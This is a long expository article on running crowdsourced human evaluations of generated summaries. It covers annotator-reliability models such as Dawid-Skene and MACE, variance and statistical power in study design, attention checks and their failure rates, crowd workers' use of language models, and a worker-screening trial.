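A majority vote gives every worker the same weight. It would be better to trust accurate workers more, but the researcher can't know who is accurate without knowing the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate both together. Their model has a table of error rates for each worker, with the probability of every possible answer for every possible truth. The estimation goes as follows:

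1. Start with a provisional truth for each summary, such as the shares of the vote. Two votes out of three for "faithful" count as a 67% probability.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the provisional truth and fill in his table. Also estimate how common each category is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each category for every summary. For a given category, multiply its overall share by the probability, from each worker's table, of the answer he gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
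4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This alternation is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Suppose that after a few rounds the model estimates that 20% of summaries are unfaithful. One worker flags 90% of the unfaithful summaries and 10% of the faithful ones. Two hastier workers each flag 30% of the unfaithful and 20% of the faithful. If the first worker flags a summary and the other two don't, the odds that it is unfaithful are (0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.7/0.8)² = 1.72, or a probability of 63%, so the model labels it unfaithful despite the majority vote. A worker who always gives the same answer doesn't affect the result, because his answer is equally likely whether the summary is faithful or not. A worker who has the scale backwards is still useful, because the model can use his table to interpret his "faithful" as "unfaithful".

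The tables need a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each has 20 independent entries, while a worker in Steen and Markert's study gave only 25 ratings.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is simpler. For every item, a worker either knows the true answer and gives it, or guesses without regard to the truth. Each worker has a trustworthiness θ, the probability that he knows, and a set of guessing habits ξ. The probability that he gives answer *a* is:

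- θ + (1 − θ) × ξ(*a*) if *a* is the true answer
- (1 − θ) × ξ(*a*) if it is not

A worker who knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of two options at random is right in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of cases. MACE, the model Hovy and colleagues used, has only five numbers per worker to estimate on a five-point scale. They fitted it with EM from 100 random starting points and kept the solution that made the observed answers most probable. In a second version, they added a prior assumption that most workers either try properly or don't try at all.

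They tested MACE on three datasets labelled by both Mechanical Turk workers and experts. For 800 pairs of sentences, where workers decided whether one followed from the other, accuracy rose from 90% with majority voting to 93%. For 462 questions about the order of events it rose from 93% to 94%, and for 177 questions about word meanings both methods reached 99%. These gains are small, and the model was more useful for identifying good workers. In the second version, θ correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or higher in all three datasets, while the correlation for a worker's average Cohen's kappa with the other workers ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

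The questions in all three collections had right answers, but judgements of coherence may not. MACE also ignores the distance between ratings, so it treats a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tried MACE on summary judgements in their screening trial.

Neither model can detect an error that most workers share, and agreement coefficients can't either. If only one worker had understood the question and given the "camera camera camera" summary full marks for consistency, that worker would have looked unreliable, and if this happened repeatedly, the model would have given their answers less weight. Researchers can supply MACE with expert answers for some items, but this helps only if those items include the kind of error that workers share.

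Honest workers who disagree with the majority also risk being removed. Fleisig and colleagues ranked workers by reliability using MACE, average kappa and CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest-ranked. In the chatbot data, kappa and MACE identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4%. In the survey data, no method classified workers more accurately than keeping everybody. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answers away from those of the genuine workers. All three methods did well on artificial random spam. The spammer labels in the chatbot and survey data are better evidence, though they came from the original researchers' checks and may contain mistakes.

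### Low agreement can go with stable averages

Researchers can rank systems without knowing the right label for each summary. Steen and Markert tested how well averaging alone works for this. They used ratings and rankings of coherence and repetition that they had collected in four studies, each with 60 native English speakers from Prolific. Each study divided the 100 articles into 20 blocks of five and assigned a separate group of three workers to each block.

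Krippendorff's alpha for the coherence ratings was only 0.22, far below any conventional threshold. Steen and Markert computed split-half reliability to see whether the system scores were still repeatable. They randomly divided the judgements into two halves with no workers or articles in common, scored the five systems in each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Over 1,000 random divisions, the average correlation was 0.96 for coherence ratings, 0.98 for coherence rankings, 0.95 for repetition ratings and 0.91 for repetition rankings.

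The two figures are compatible because each system's score in one half is an average of about 150 judgements. If the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that average would have a standard error of 0.12, far less than the 1.73 points between the best and worst systems.

Even with a split-half reliability of 0.96, similar systems may still be ranked in the wrong order. The reference summaries scored 4.33 and a sentence-rewriting system scored 4.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. Swapping those two scores would give a set that still had a correlation of 0.985 with the original, because with so few systems the correlation depends mostly on the distance between the top and bottom scores.

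Both halves also share the same platform, instructions and recruitment period, so a shared misreading would appear in both. *GENIE* (2021), a framework for evaluating generated text with crowd workers, addresses the last of these limits by spreading the annotations over several days.

Professional judges also agree more on averages over many texts than on single texts. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three translators from a pool of six or seven mark errors in each machine translation. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how closely raters agreed in ranking the systems. For single documents, the average tau was 0.40 for translations into German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that two raters shared, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

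### Three annotators and false differences

Averaging scores over many articles doesn't remove the effect of the workers' tastes. In the imagined study, A and B each summarise 100 articles and three workers score every summary. A worker's strictness doesn't affect the gap between A and B, because he scores both. But he may like A's short sentences, and that preference would affect his scores across all 100 articles.

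The uncertainty in the gap therefore has three parts. Its variance, which is the square of the standard error, is:

*V*(workers)/*M* + *V*(articles)/*N* + *V*(rest)/(*NK*)

*M* is the total number of workers, *N* the number of articles and *K* the number of judgements per summary. *V*(workers) measures how much workers differ in their preference for A over B, *V*(articles) measures how much A's advantage varies between articles, and *V*(rest) covers all other variation.

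With invented values of 0.09, 0.64 and 1.69 and three workers, the variance is 0.030 + 0.006 + 0.006 = 0.042, and the standard error is about 0.21. Most of the variance comes from the workers. An ordinary t-test, which checks whether an average difference is larger than chance would explain, treats the 300 differences between A and B as independent and gives a standard error of only 0.09. If A and B are equally good, the test will find a significant difference in about 39% of such studies, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

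More articles would make the problem worse. If the same three workers judged 1,000 articles, the t-test's estimate of uncertainty would be much smaller, but the workers' preferences would affect the result as much as before. The rate of false findings would rise to about 75%.

Steen and Markert obtained a very similar figure from real data. They estimated from their ratings how much workers and articles varied, then simulated ratings in which all systems were equally good, so any significant difference was a type I error. Each simulated study had 100 articles, three judgements per summary and between 3 and 300 workers in total, and they ran 2,000 trials per design. When three workers judged everything, about 40% of the trials gave a significant result at the 5% level. This problem affected both the t-test and a randomisation test, which repeatedly swaps the systems' scores at random. With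 60 workers, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high. It fell to 5% only when every worker judged a single article and the researchers averaged the judgements for each article before testing.

The number of workers can also be misleading if a few of them do most of the work. If one of 60 workers supplies half of the judgements and the others split the rest equally, the workers' preferences add as much uncertainty as they would with four workers who shared the judgements equally. Riley and colleagues note that workloads are likely to be moderately uneven when a platform lets people do as many tasks as they like.

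### Mixed-effects models

A statistical test can allow for the workers' preferences if the analysis includes them. Mixed-effects models do this by splitting a rating into parts. The fixed effects are what the researcher wants to know, here the quality of each system. The random effects are deviations due to the particular workers and articles in the study, which the model treats as samples from larger populations. Steen and Markert used a version for ordered ratings:

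logit P(*Y* ≤ *c*) = μ(*c*) − (system + worker + article)

*Y* is the rating and *c* is a point on the scale. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and μ(*c*) sets the boundary between *c* and the next rating up. A better system, a more lenient worker or an easier article lowers the chance of a rating of *c* or below.

For each worker, the random intercept represents how lenient or strict they are overall, and the random slopes represent their preferences for particular systems. The random effects for articles likewise allow some articles to be harder than others, and harder for some systems than for others. A model with intercepts alone would correct for strict workers but not for the preferences that cause most of the false findings.

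Researchers can also design the study so that a simple test is valid. In Steen and Markert's design, no worker appears in two blocks, so the average difference between A and B in each block is independent of the others. Testing the 20 block averages instead of the 300 separate differences removes the problem. Researchers have to set up this design before collecting judgements, since workers who take as many tasks as they like will appear in more than one block.

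### Statistical power

A study can miss a real difference as well as report a false one. Its statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer the second of two dialogue systems. A study with 100 people would have over 80% power to detect that preference, while one with 25 people would have about 30%.

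Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. In a study of 25 people, at least 18 must prefer the second system for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Every significant result in its favour therefore shows a preference of at least 72%, even though the true figure is 65%. If researchers publish only significant results, the literature will overstate the improvement.

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation before collecting any data:

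1. Assume a true difference between the systems, and assume how much workers and texts vary.
2. Generate artificial ratings on these assumptions for a study of the planned size.
3. Run the planned statistical test on them.
4. Repeat this many times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction.

The assumptions are hard to choose because few papers report how much their workers varied. Card and colleagues took estimates from several large collections of ratings, some with as many as 20 ratings per text, and used them to simulate the most common design at a 2019 conference, which had three workers and 100 items. In the more variable setting, which was typical of their collections, this design had too little power unless the systems differed by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, twice the gap between A and B before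 any dilution. Even in the less variable setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more workers per item.

### More summaries or more judgements per summary

Card and colleagues conclude that studies need larger samples, "particularly by using more workers per item", while Steen and Markert advise against repeated judgements of the same summary when the aim is to rank systems. The contradiction mostly disappears when the total number of workers is distinguished from the number of judgements per summary. In Card and colleagues' simulations, each worker rates every item, so adding workers per item also increases the total number of workers and judgements. Steen and Markert hold the total number of judgements fixed.

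In the formula for the variance, a fixed budget fixes the total number of judgements, *NK*. If the number of workers also stays the same, only the article term can change, and it is smallest when every judgement goes to a new article. With the same invented values as before and 60 workers, the power to detect the gap between A and B is:

| Design | Standard error | No random answers (gap 0.40) | 30% random (gap 0.28) | 50% random (gap 0.20) |
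|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 articles, three judgements each | 0.116 | 93% | 67% | 40% |
| 300 articles, one judgement each | 0.096 | 99% | 83% | 55% |

The figures are based on the assumption that random answers don't change the variance. Each worker reads five articles in both designs, so the second design costs no more in wages. It requires summaries of 200 more articles, but these cost little because the systems write them.

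Statisticians call the first design crossed, because several workers judge the same articles, and the second nested, because each worker judges a separate set. Steen and Markert drew small studies of both kinds from their data and compared the system scores with those of the full study. Scores from the nested samples were always at least as close to the full study's as those from the crossed samples, and usually closer. In simulations with equal budgets, the nested design always had more power, especially with few judgements. Steen and Markert also varied the number of workers between 3 and 75 while keeping 100 articles and three judgements per summary, and power dropped sharply with only a few workers.

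The translation study by Riley and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They simulated evaluations by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings of sentences or short passages, and measured how often a second evaluation would confirm the direction of every significant difference in the first. One rating for each of *n* documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of *n*/2. Assigning all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater also helped, roughly doubling stability for German compared with assigning translations freely. The raters were professionals, and Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may apply less well to other raters. Crowd workers may well differ more from one another, but a nested design with a large pool reduces that source of error too.

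The choice of articles is itself a considerable source of error. *Better than Random* (Ruan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) drew five random samples of items from each of 16 collections of human judgements. In 87.5% of the collections, the samples did not all rank the systems in the same order. If a set of 100 articles is unrepresentative, collecting three careful opinions on each article can't correct the error.

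More recent work shows that the best way to split a labelling budget depends on what the judgements are for. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examines how well a few labels predict the answers of a whole panel of annotators. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. A second additional label on the same item improved the forecast by only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

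Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach a different conclusion for a different task, in which two models try to reproduce human ratings. In their simulations, when the measure was the average distance between a model's answer and the human average for each item, collecting more ratings per item, in some cases as many as 100, was better than adding items. This makes sense because an error in the human average directly distorts the distance. When they only counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items was better.

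That simulation treated ratings of different items as independent, as if no worker judged more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real workers together with their ratings. In one dataset, the same people had judged comments for toxicity in batches of 20. When the analysis accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues recommend considering more annotators per item, but for accuracy on the toxicity data, the best split was still one rating per comment. For most measures on the chatbot data, the best split was 40 or more ratings per item.

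A researcher who wants to rank summarisers by their average ratings should therefore collect judgements on more summaries rather than more judgements on each one. She needs repeated judgements to learn how opinions about one summary are distributed, or when each label has to be right, for example to test whether an automatic metric can identify unfaithful summaries.

### Measuring agreement with single judgements

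With only one judgement per summary, researchers can't measure agreement. They also can't use the median, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model or MACE, which all need several answers to the same question. A reader could reasonably ask how anyone would notice if the workers had misunderstood the task.

The researcher can answer this by giving a random subset of the summaries to several workers. In the study with 300 articles, she could have three workers judge 50 of them and one worker judge each of the rest. This takes 100 extra judgements per system, or a third more. If she can't increase the budget, she can cover 200 articles instead of 300, which is still twice as many as in the crossed design. The subset should be much larger than a 20-item pilot, which shows little, and she should mix it into the main task so that the same workers judge it under the same conditions.

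Split-half reliability doesn't require several workers to rate the same summaries, because the two halves contain different articles. It directly shows whether another group of workers with other articles would produce similar system scores, which matters more for a ranking than agreement on single summaries. But it can't distinguish careful workers from careless ones, and it can be high even when many answers are random, if the gap between systems is large. To detect those answers, researchers need items for which they already know what an attentive worker would say.

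## Attention checks: how they are built and how many workers fail them

The simplest attention check tells workers which answer to give. A line such as "For this item, please select 2" appears among the coherence ratings, and a worker who selects anything else was probably not reading. The item is easy to write, and a worker who clicks at random on a five-point scale has a one in five chance of passing. But a pass shows only that the worker read that one line, and someone who skims the page for odd instructions can pass without reading any of the summaries. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the check in the summaries, so that workers have to read them to pass.

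### Planted summaries, sentences and questions

One kind of attention check places an unrelated summary among the real ones. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) had Mechanical Turk workers rate summaries of news articles and Reddit posts from 1 to 7. Each task showed one text and six summaries in random order, and one of the six consisted of two random sentences from the other collection. For example, a Reddit post about a pirate show in Portugal appeared with two sentences from a news report about an unexplained death. Lai and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who did not give the unrelated summary a 1 for both accuracy and coverage. They released the tasks in ten batches and barred workers who had failed from later batches.

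A worker who clicks at random has a 1 in 49 chance of giving both required scores, so very few pass by luck, but anyone who gives every summary a 1 will pass. The rule may have been too strict for honest workers. Their instructions defined accuracy so that a summary with any information that was not in the text could score at most 5. A worker who gave the stray summary a 2 had therefore noticed the problem and followed the definition, but still failed the check.

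An attention check for faithfulness judgements can be a single planted sentence. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, collected human judgements to test their automatic metric, QAGS. Mechanical Turk workers read an article and decided whether each sentence of a summary, shown one at a time, was consistent with it. The researchers added an exact copy of an article sentence, which is consistent by definition, and a corrupted mixture of two article sentences, which is inconsistent. Workers who always give the same answer get one of these wrong, but workers who choose between the two answers at random get both right a quarter of the time.

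The instructions may have made these items easier than they look, because they told workers to mark copied sentences as consistent and ungrammatical ones as inconsistent. If the mixture is ungrammatical, a worker can reject it without looking at the article.

Researchers can also ask a question about the text. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020), in which crowd workers compared computer-written stories based on the same prompt, found that checks copied from the text, such as whether a certain keyword was in the title, were ineffective, probably because workers could answer them by glancing at the title. Simple true-or-false statements written by hand for each prompt, such as "The protagonist is a child", worked very well. The researchers also reviewed every statement that fewer than 80% of workers had answered correctly, to make sure that it was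 not too difficult. Other studies could easily do the same.

Some checks target a particular shortcut. In *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summary judgements, workers who checked facts in long texts could see a language model's verdict on each summary sentence, with its reasons, and might simply accept it. Comparing workers with one another would hardly reveal this. They overruled the model in only 976 of 24,399 judgements (4%), so someone who always accepted its verdict would match a careful colleague about 96% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced 20% of the tasks with checks whose answers they had fixed in advance, and used these to find workers who accepted the model's verdicts blindly. Such a check can expose these workers only if the verdict shown is wrong.

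### Working time and written reasons

A minimum working time is a check that needs no planted items. Wang and colleagues set a lenient one, failing anyone who finished a summary in less than 30 seconds. The 72 people who wrote summaries for Lai and colleagues read 358 words a minute on average, so they would have covered about 180 words in 30 seconds, while the average news article in that study had 223. The limit therefore catches workers who almost certainly did not read the article, but it may miss others who did not read it.

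Long working times are even less informative. The workers who rated the summaries for Lai and colleagues took 13.5 minutes per task on average, but some of them explained that workers keep up to 25 tasks open in browser tabs at once. A recorded time of ten minutes can therefore include only ten seconds of work.

Requiring workers to write a few words makes it more laborious to click through a task. Wang and colleagues required a short explanation for every decision, and Lai and colleagues had workers write a title for each text before rating its summaries. The drawback is that someone has to read what the workers write.

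### Deliberately damaged texts

Most judgements of quality have no single right answer, but a researcher who deliberately damages a text knows that the original is better. Yvette Graham and colleagues used this idea in direct assessment, a method for judging machine translations. In *QAScore*, Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) adapted it to computer-written questions. Their workers read a passage with the intended answer highlighted, then moved sliders to show how far they agreed with four statements about a question, for instance that it was easy to understand.

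To damage a question, Ji and colleagues replaced a random run of words with an equally long run from another passage. A question of nine to fifteen words lost four of them, but kept its first and last words. Each task contained 20 questions about the same passage:

- 11 originals, one from each of ten systems and one written by a person
- 6 damaged copies, including one of the human-written question
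- 3 exact repeats, which show whether a worker scores the same question consistently

They then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each worker's scores. The test ranks the differences in score between each original and its damaged copy by size, then calculates how likely it is that differences favouring the originals would outweigh the others this clearly by chance. They kept the worker if this probability was below 5%.

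This method has advantages over a single trick item. One slip does not disqualify a worker, and strict and lenient workers both pass if they can tell a sound question from a broken one. Workers who give everything the same score fail, because the difference between their scores for the two versions is always zero. The method also tests judgement to some extent, since workers have to notice that a question no longer makes sense. It works less well when a system's original question was already nonsense, because an honest worker may give both versions the lowest score.

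The 5% limit is less strict than it seems because the 24 differences from one task (six pairs with four ratings each) are not independent. If a worker puts all four sliders in the same random position for each question, the task yields only six independent differences, each counted four times, and a test on all 24 will pass about 22% of such workers.

Ji and colleagues ran the whole evaluation twice, and the system scores from the two runs correlated at 0.955. This is good evidence that the procedure gives stable scores for these 11 systems. Both runs included the filter, so the correlation does not show how much the filter contributed. A wide gap between systems can also inflate the correlation, just as it can inflate split-half reliability.

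### How many workers fail

The most alarming failure rate comes from *Real-World Summarization*, in which Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) evaluated hotel highlights. These are short texts that a language model writes from a hotel's description to show what is special about it. After three pilot studies, they recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific with approval rates above 90% and promised a bonus to everyone who passed the attention checks. Each worker compared ten highlights with the hotels' descriptions and marked any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify. Two of the ten highlights were attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River.

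Schmidtová and colleagues found that only 24% of their workers, about 30 people, passed the attention checks. Their study cost almost £800, including the pilots. If they had kept only the workers who passed, they would have had about 240 of the 992 judgements, too few to cover each of the 496 highlights even once. They used all the judgements and acknowledged that the quality was unsatisfactory.

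Many of the workers who failed had marked too many passages as errors, so failing did not necessarily mean that a worker had skipped the reading. Experts from the company examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they could not quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

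The same paper also used an older set of judgements of hotel highlights, in which workers only had to say whether a highlight contained an invention, a contradiction, both or neither. Each worker saw one attention check, a highlight with a very prominent invention. Removing workers who missed it reduced the number of judgements per highlight from 30 to between 19 and 22. If workers in the newer study had passed each of their two checks independently at this rate, between 40% and 54% would have passed both, so the extra check explains only part of the difference between the studies. The rest may come from the harder task, the longer texts or the workers themselves.

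In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), annotators read 48 Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, to people in general or to one particular person, which is a different task from judging generated text. Four comments served as attention checks. Their answers were clear only from the surrounding discussion, which annotators could open through a link. Hartmann removed everyone who scored below chance on these four, then kept only the more accurate half of the remaining annotators. This left 20 of the 48 annotators (41 Prolific workers and seven local students), so about 40 must have passed the check and only about eight failed it. Hartmann discarded 23 of the Prolific workers, most of them for being in the less accurate half rather than for failing the check.

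| Study | Check | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* | Hand-written true-or-false statements | Responses | 15% failed |
| Schmidtová and colleagues, older data | One highlight with a prominent invention | Judgements per highlight | 27–37% removed |
| Schmidtová and colleagues, newer data | Two planted highlights among ten | Workers | 76% failed |
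| Hartmann | Four comments that need context, then selection by accuracy | Workers | 56% discarded |

These percentages can't be used to rank the crowds by carelessness. Two are percentages of workers and two are percentages of answers. If one careless worker out of ten does half of the tasks, 10% of workers fail but 50% of answers do. More checks, harder checks and stricter rules all raise the failure rate for the same group of people. A platform filter or an earlier test may also have already removed the workers most likely to fail. The same caution applies to the 69% pass rate in the 200-worker screening trial by Zhang and colleagues.

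Checks also differ in how easily workers can pass them by luck. Suppose that each response in the story study came with one true-or-false statement, that attentive workers always answered correctly and that the others guessed. Half of the guesses would be right, so a failure rate of 15% would mean that 30% of the responses were guesses. Excluding the failures would remove only half of these, and nearly 18% of the remaining responses (15 of every 85) would still be random, enough to shrink a gap of 0.40 between two systems to 0.33. The researchers replaced the failed responses with new ones, but replacements from the same kind of workers would have the same problem.

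If the check had been a single question that can't be passed by luck, 30% of the same workers would have failed it, and the data would have been cleaner. A high failure rate may therefore mean that the check filters workers better. Readers need the check's wording, pass rule and number of answer options to interpret its failure rate, but few papers mention attention checks at all.

### What checks cost

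Researchers pay for planted items as well as real ones. Two of the ten highlights in the newer hotel study were checks, as were 20% of the tasks in *UniSumEval*. In *QAScore*, nine of the 20 questions were damaged copies or repeats. Discarding workers costs even more. Hartmann paid the Prolific workers $40.98 per 100 comments, but the cost per 100 usable comments was $93.33 because the discarded workers had to be paid too.

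Honest workers fail checks as well. Suppose a careful worker gets 5% of checks wrong. If he has to pass all four checks, he has a 19% chance of being excluded. Allowing one mistake reduces this to 1.4%, but someone who guesses on true-or-false checks then passes 31% of the time instead of 6%. With five answer options, a guesser who is allowed one mistake passes only 2.7% of the time. Using checks with more options is therefore better than requiring a perfect record.

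Difficult checks make the problem worse. Hartmann's annotators chose from three options and had to get at least two of the four comments right to pass. Someone who gets such comments right 70% of the time would fail 8% of the time, while a guesser would pass 41% of the time. The check probably removed some of the better annotators, since only two of the seven students got through the whole selection, even though the students' average accuracy over all comments was 80.8%, compared with 78.5% for the group that Hartmann kept.

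A worker who fails may also lose pay for work they did properly. Schmidtová and colleagues limited this risk by paying everyone £8 an hour, plus £4.60 to those who passed. Wang and colleagues paid 15 cents per summary and added 85 cents only if the worker passed all the checks, so one mistake could cost a worker most of the fee. Rejecting the work is harsher still, because it can also exclude the worker from other studies. On Mechanical Turk, a worker with 1,000 completed tasks fell below a 99% approval rate with the eleventh rejection, and lost access to every study that required that rate.

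Exclusion can also change whose opinions the study measures. Suppose 40% of workers are slow readers who prefer system B by 0.30 points, and the other 60% prefer system A by 0.30. The average gap is 0.06 in favour of A. If a time-pressured check removes half of the slow readers and a tenth of the others, slow readers make up only 27% of the remaining sample, and the gap more than doubles to 0.14 even though no worker's preference has changed. Fleisig and colleagues saw a similar shift when they removed too many raters.

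Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the exclusion rule before they see the ratings and publishing results with and without the excluded workers. If the two rankings differ, readers will know that the conclusion depends on the rule.

### Inattention and poor judgement

A worker can pass every check and still judge badly. A summary about the wrong event is much easier to recognise than one that gets a single detail wrong. The workers who misjudged the consistency of the "camera camera camera" summary had evidently read it, so they would probably have passed most attention checks.

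For the QAGS judgements, Wang and colleagues combined planted sentences with a time limit, written explanations and a 98% approval rate, but workers still often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.51 for summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 0.34 for summaries of articles from XSum, a collection of British news stories.

Part of the trouble with XSum came from the articles. XSum uses the first sentence of each story as its reference summary and removes it from the article, so facts that appeared only in that sentence, such as first names, are missing from the text. Workers therefore struggled to tell whether a summary had invented those facts, and excluding workers without fixing the articles would have penalized them for the missing text. Wang and colleagues put the sentence back before collecting judgements.

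Making the checks subtler doesn't fully solve this. If an item is hard enough to test judgement, attentive workers will sometimes get it wrong, so failing it doesn't prove carelessness. Subtle errors are better suited to a qualification test, which openly tests skill, or to training, where the researcher can explain the right answer.

### Workers who use language models

A worker who uses a language model to do the task is a different problem, because the answers may be fluent, relevant and consistent. Language models can also pass standard attention checks, so passing one is weaker evidence than it used to be that a person read the text.

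Most evidence on crowd workers' use of language models concerns written answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models when producing text. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used models for open-ended questions. Neither figure measures how many workers use a model to choose a rating from 1 to 5. Workers have less to gain from a model when they only have to click a number, but if they must read a long article first, the reading takes as much effort as it would for a written answer.

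The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, is also about written answers. Its figure of 44 in 100 is a share of researchers, not of workers, and it was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing. Researchers who worry about the problem may also have been more willing to respond. The survey had 155 respondents in total, including people who had never collected written answers from crowds, and nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

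Of the 44 who had noticed model use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions:

- 21 warned workers not to use models.
- 19 included attention checks.
- 10 disabled copying and pasting.
- 6 added CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

Five of the ten who had expected the problem but done nothing were unsure what to do. These numbers can't show which precautions work, because they leave out researchers who noticed no model use, some of whom may have prevented it. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning might give workers the idea of using a model. They also cite later work by Veselovsky and colleagues, which found that measures such as disabling copy and paste can reduce model use but not eliminate it.

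Of the 44 researchers who suspected that workers had used a model, 25 excluded the answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analysed them separately and 6 kept them without special treatment (some did more than one of these). Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and 13 took no action. The usual evidence is style or speed, but neither proves that a worker used a model. Very fast work may justify excluding an answer whatever the cause, but withholding pay because someone's prose seems too smooth is much harder to justify.

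Ratings contain no prose to examine for signs that workers used a model, and agreement statistics won't reveal it either. If several workers consult the same model, their ratings will probably agree better than before, and any mistake the model makes will look like a consensus. This would be especially damaging in a study that uses human ratings to test a model judge, because the judge would score well partly because its answers resemble those of the model the workers consulted.

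Researchers who need human opinions may have to give up some of the anonymity and scale of crowdsourcing. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when no other precaution is enough. One of their respondents already prefers a smaller in-house group and regularly spot-checks its answers.

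## Screening workers beforehand: a trial with 200 workers

Attention checks find workers who are not reading. Researchers can also test workers' judgement before admitting them, as Zhang and colleagues did in a trial with 200 workers on Mechanical Turk. The platform has since closed, so the trial's prices and pass rates come from a workforce that no longer exists in that form.

### From 200 workers to 12

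The workers had to pass the platform's filters (United States, more than 1,000 approved tasks, 99% approval rate). They joined in four rounds of 50, in case the time or day affected who took part. The first stage began with training on six qualities: understandability, compactness, grammaticality, coherence, faithfulness and saliency.

The test consisted of three articles with one summary each. Workers said whether each summary had each of the six qualities, yes or no, and Zhang and colleagues compared these answers with their own. The last article also came with an attention check. Workers then received one of four grades:

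| Grade | Attention check | Mistakes | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Passed | None | 8 |
| Silver | Passed | One | 18 |
| Bronze | Passed | More than one | 112 |
| Block | Failed | Any number | 62 |

Of the 200 workers, 31% failed the attention check. Of the 138 who passed, 112 failed the test of judgement because they differed from the researchers on at least two answers. A test this strict also turns away good workers. Someone who agrees with the researchers on 90% of such questions has a 55% chance of differing on two or more of the 18 answers and failing.

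The 26 gold and silver workers went on to an endurance stage of ten tasks, each about five minutes long. In each task they read an article and scored four summaries of it for saliency from 1 to 10. Seven never started, seven gave up partway, and 12 finished. Everyone who finished passed, whatever scores they gave. The researchers chose ten tasks partly because they needed at least eight from each worker to tell agreement from random noise.

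One of the 12 workers usually submitted the task in less time than the researchers allowed for reading the article. Without this worker, the group's alpha rose from 0.40 to 0.45. But the researchers assumed a reading speed of 130 words a minute, while the people who wrote summaries for Lai and colleagues read 358 on average. The worker's speed alone therefore doesn't prove that they skipped the articles.

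The two stages cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. That sum appears to include paying all 26 qualified workers for all ten endurance tasks, so the actual cost was probably somewhat lower.

### Agreement on a new task

The 12 workers then received 30 tasks of a different kind. In each task, they scored from 1 to 5 how well each of four machine-written summaries covered a reference summary, and how well the reference covered each of them. Eight workers finished all 30 within a week, and their alpha was 0.534.

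Zhang and colleagues gave the same 30 tasks to 276 workers who met the same requirements for location and past record but had not taken the test. These workers had an alpha of only 0.080, so requiring a 99% approval rate did little to ensure agreement on this task. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted workers, reached an alpha of 0.513, nearly the same as the screened group's.

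The test may not account for all of the gap between 0.534 and 0.080. The screened workers had also completed the training and ten practice tasks. They then did 30 coverage tasks, while the unscreened workers did two on average and had little time to start using the scale consistently. A future trial could separate these effects by giving an unselected group the same training and practice.

### Filtering the answers afterwards

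The usual alternative is to let everyone work and discard bad answers later. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 276 unscreened workers, who had supplied 20 sets of answers for each task. They kept only the 25 workers who had taken long enough to read the texts and had done at least three tasks, but alpha hardly changed. They also split the 20 workers on each task into four groups of five and treated each group's median as one worker's answer, which raised alpha to 0.188. This comparison favors the unscreened workers, because medians of five answers vary less than single answers.

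MACE did better. The researchers kept only workers whose estimated trustworthiness was above a threshold:

| | Screened beforehand | MACE, 0.5 | MACE, 0.6 | MACE, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers kept | 4% of 200 | 19.2% of 276 | 15.9% of 276 | 7.6% of 276 |
| Tasks covered | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Average workers per task | 8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.534 | 0.380 | 0.472 | 0.754 |

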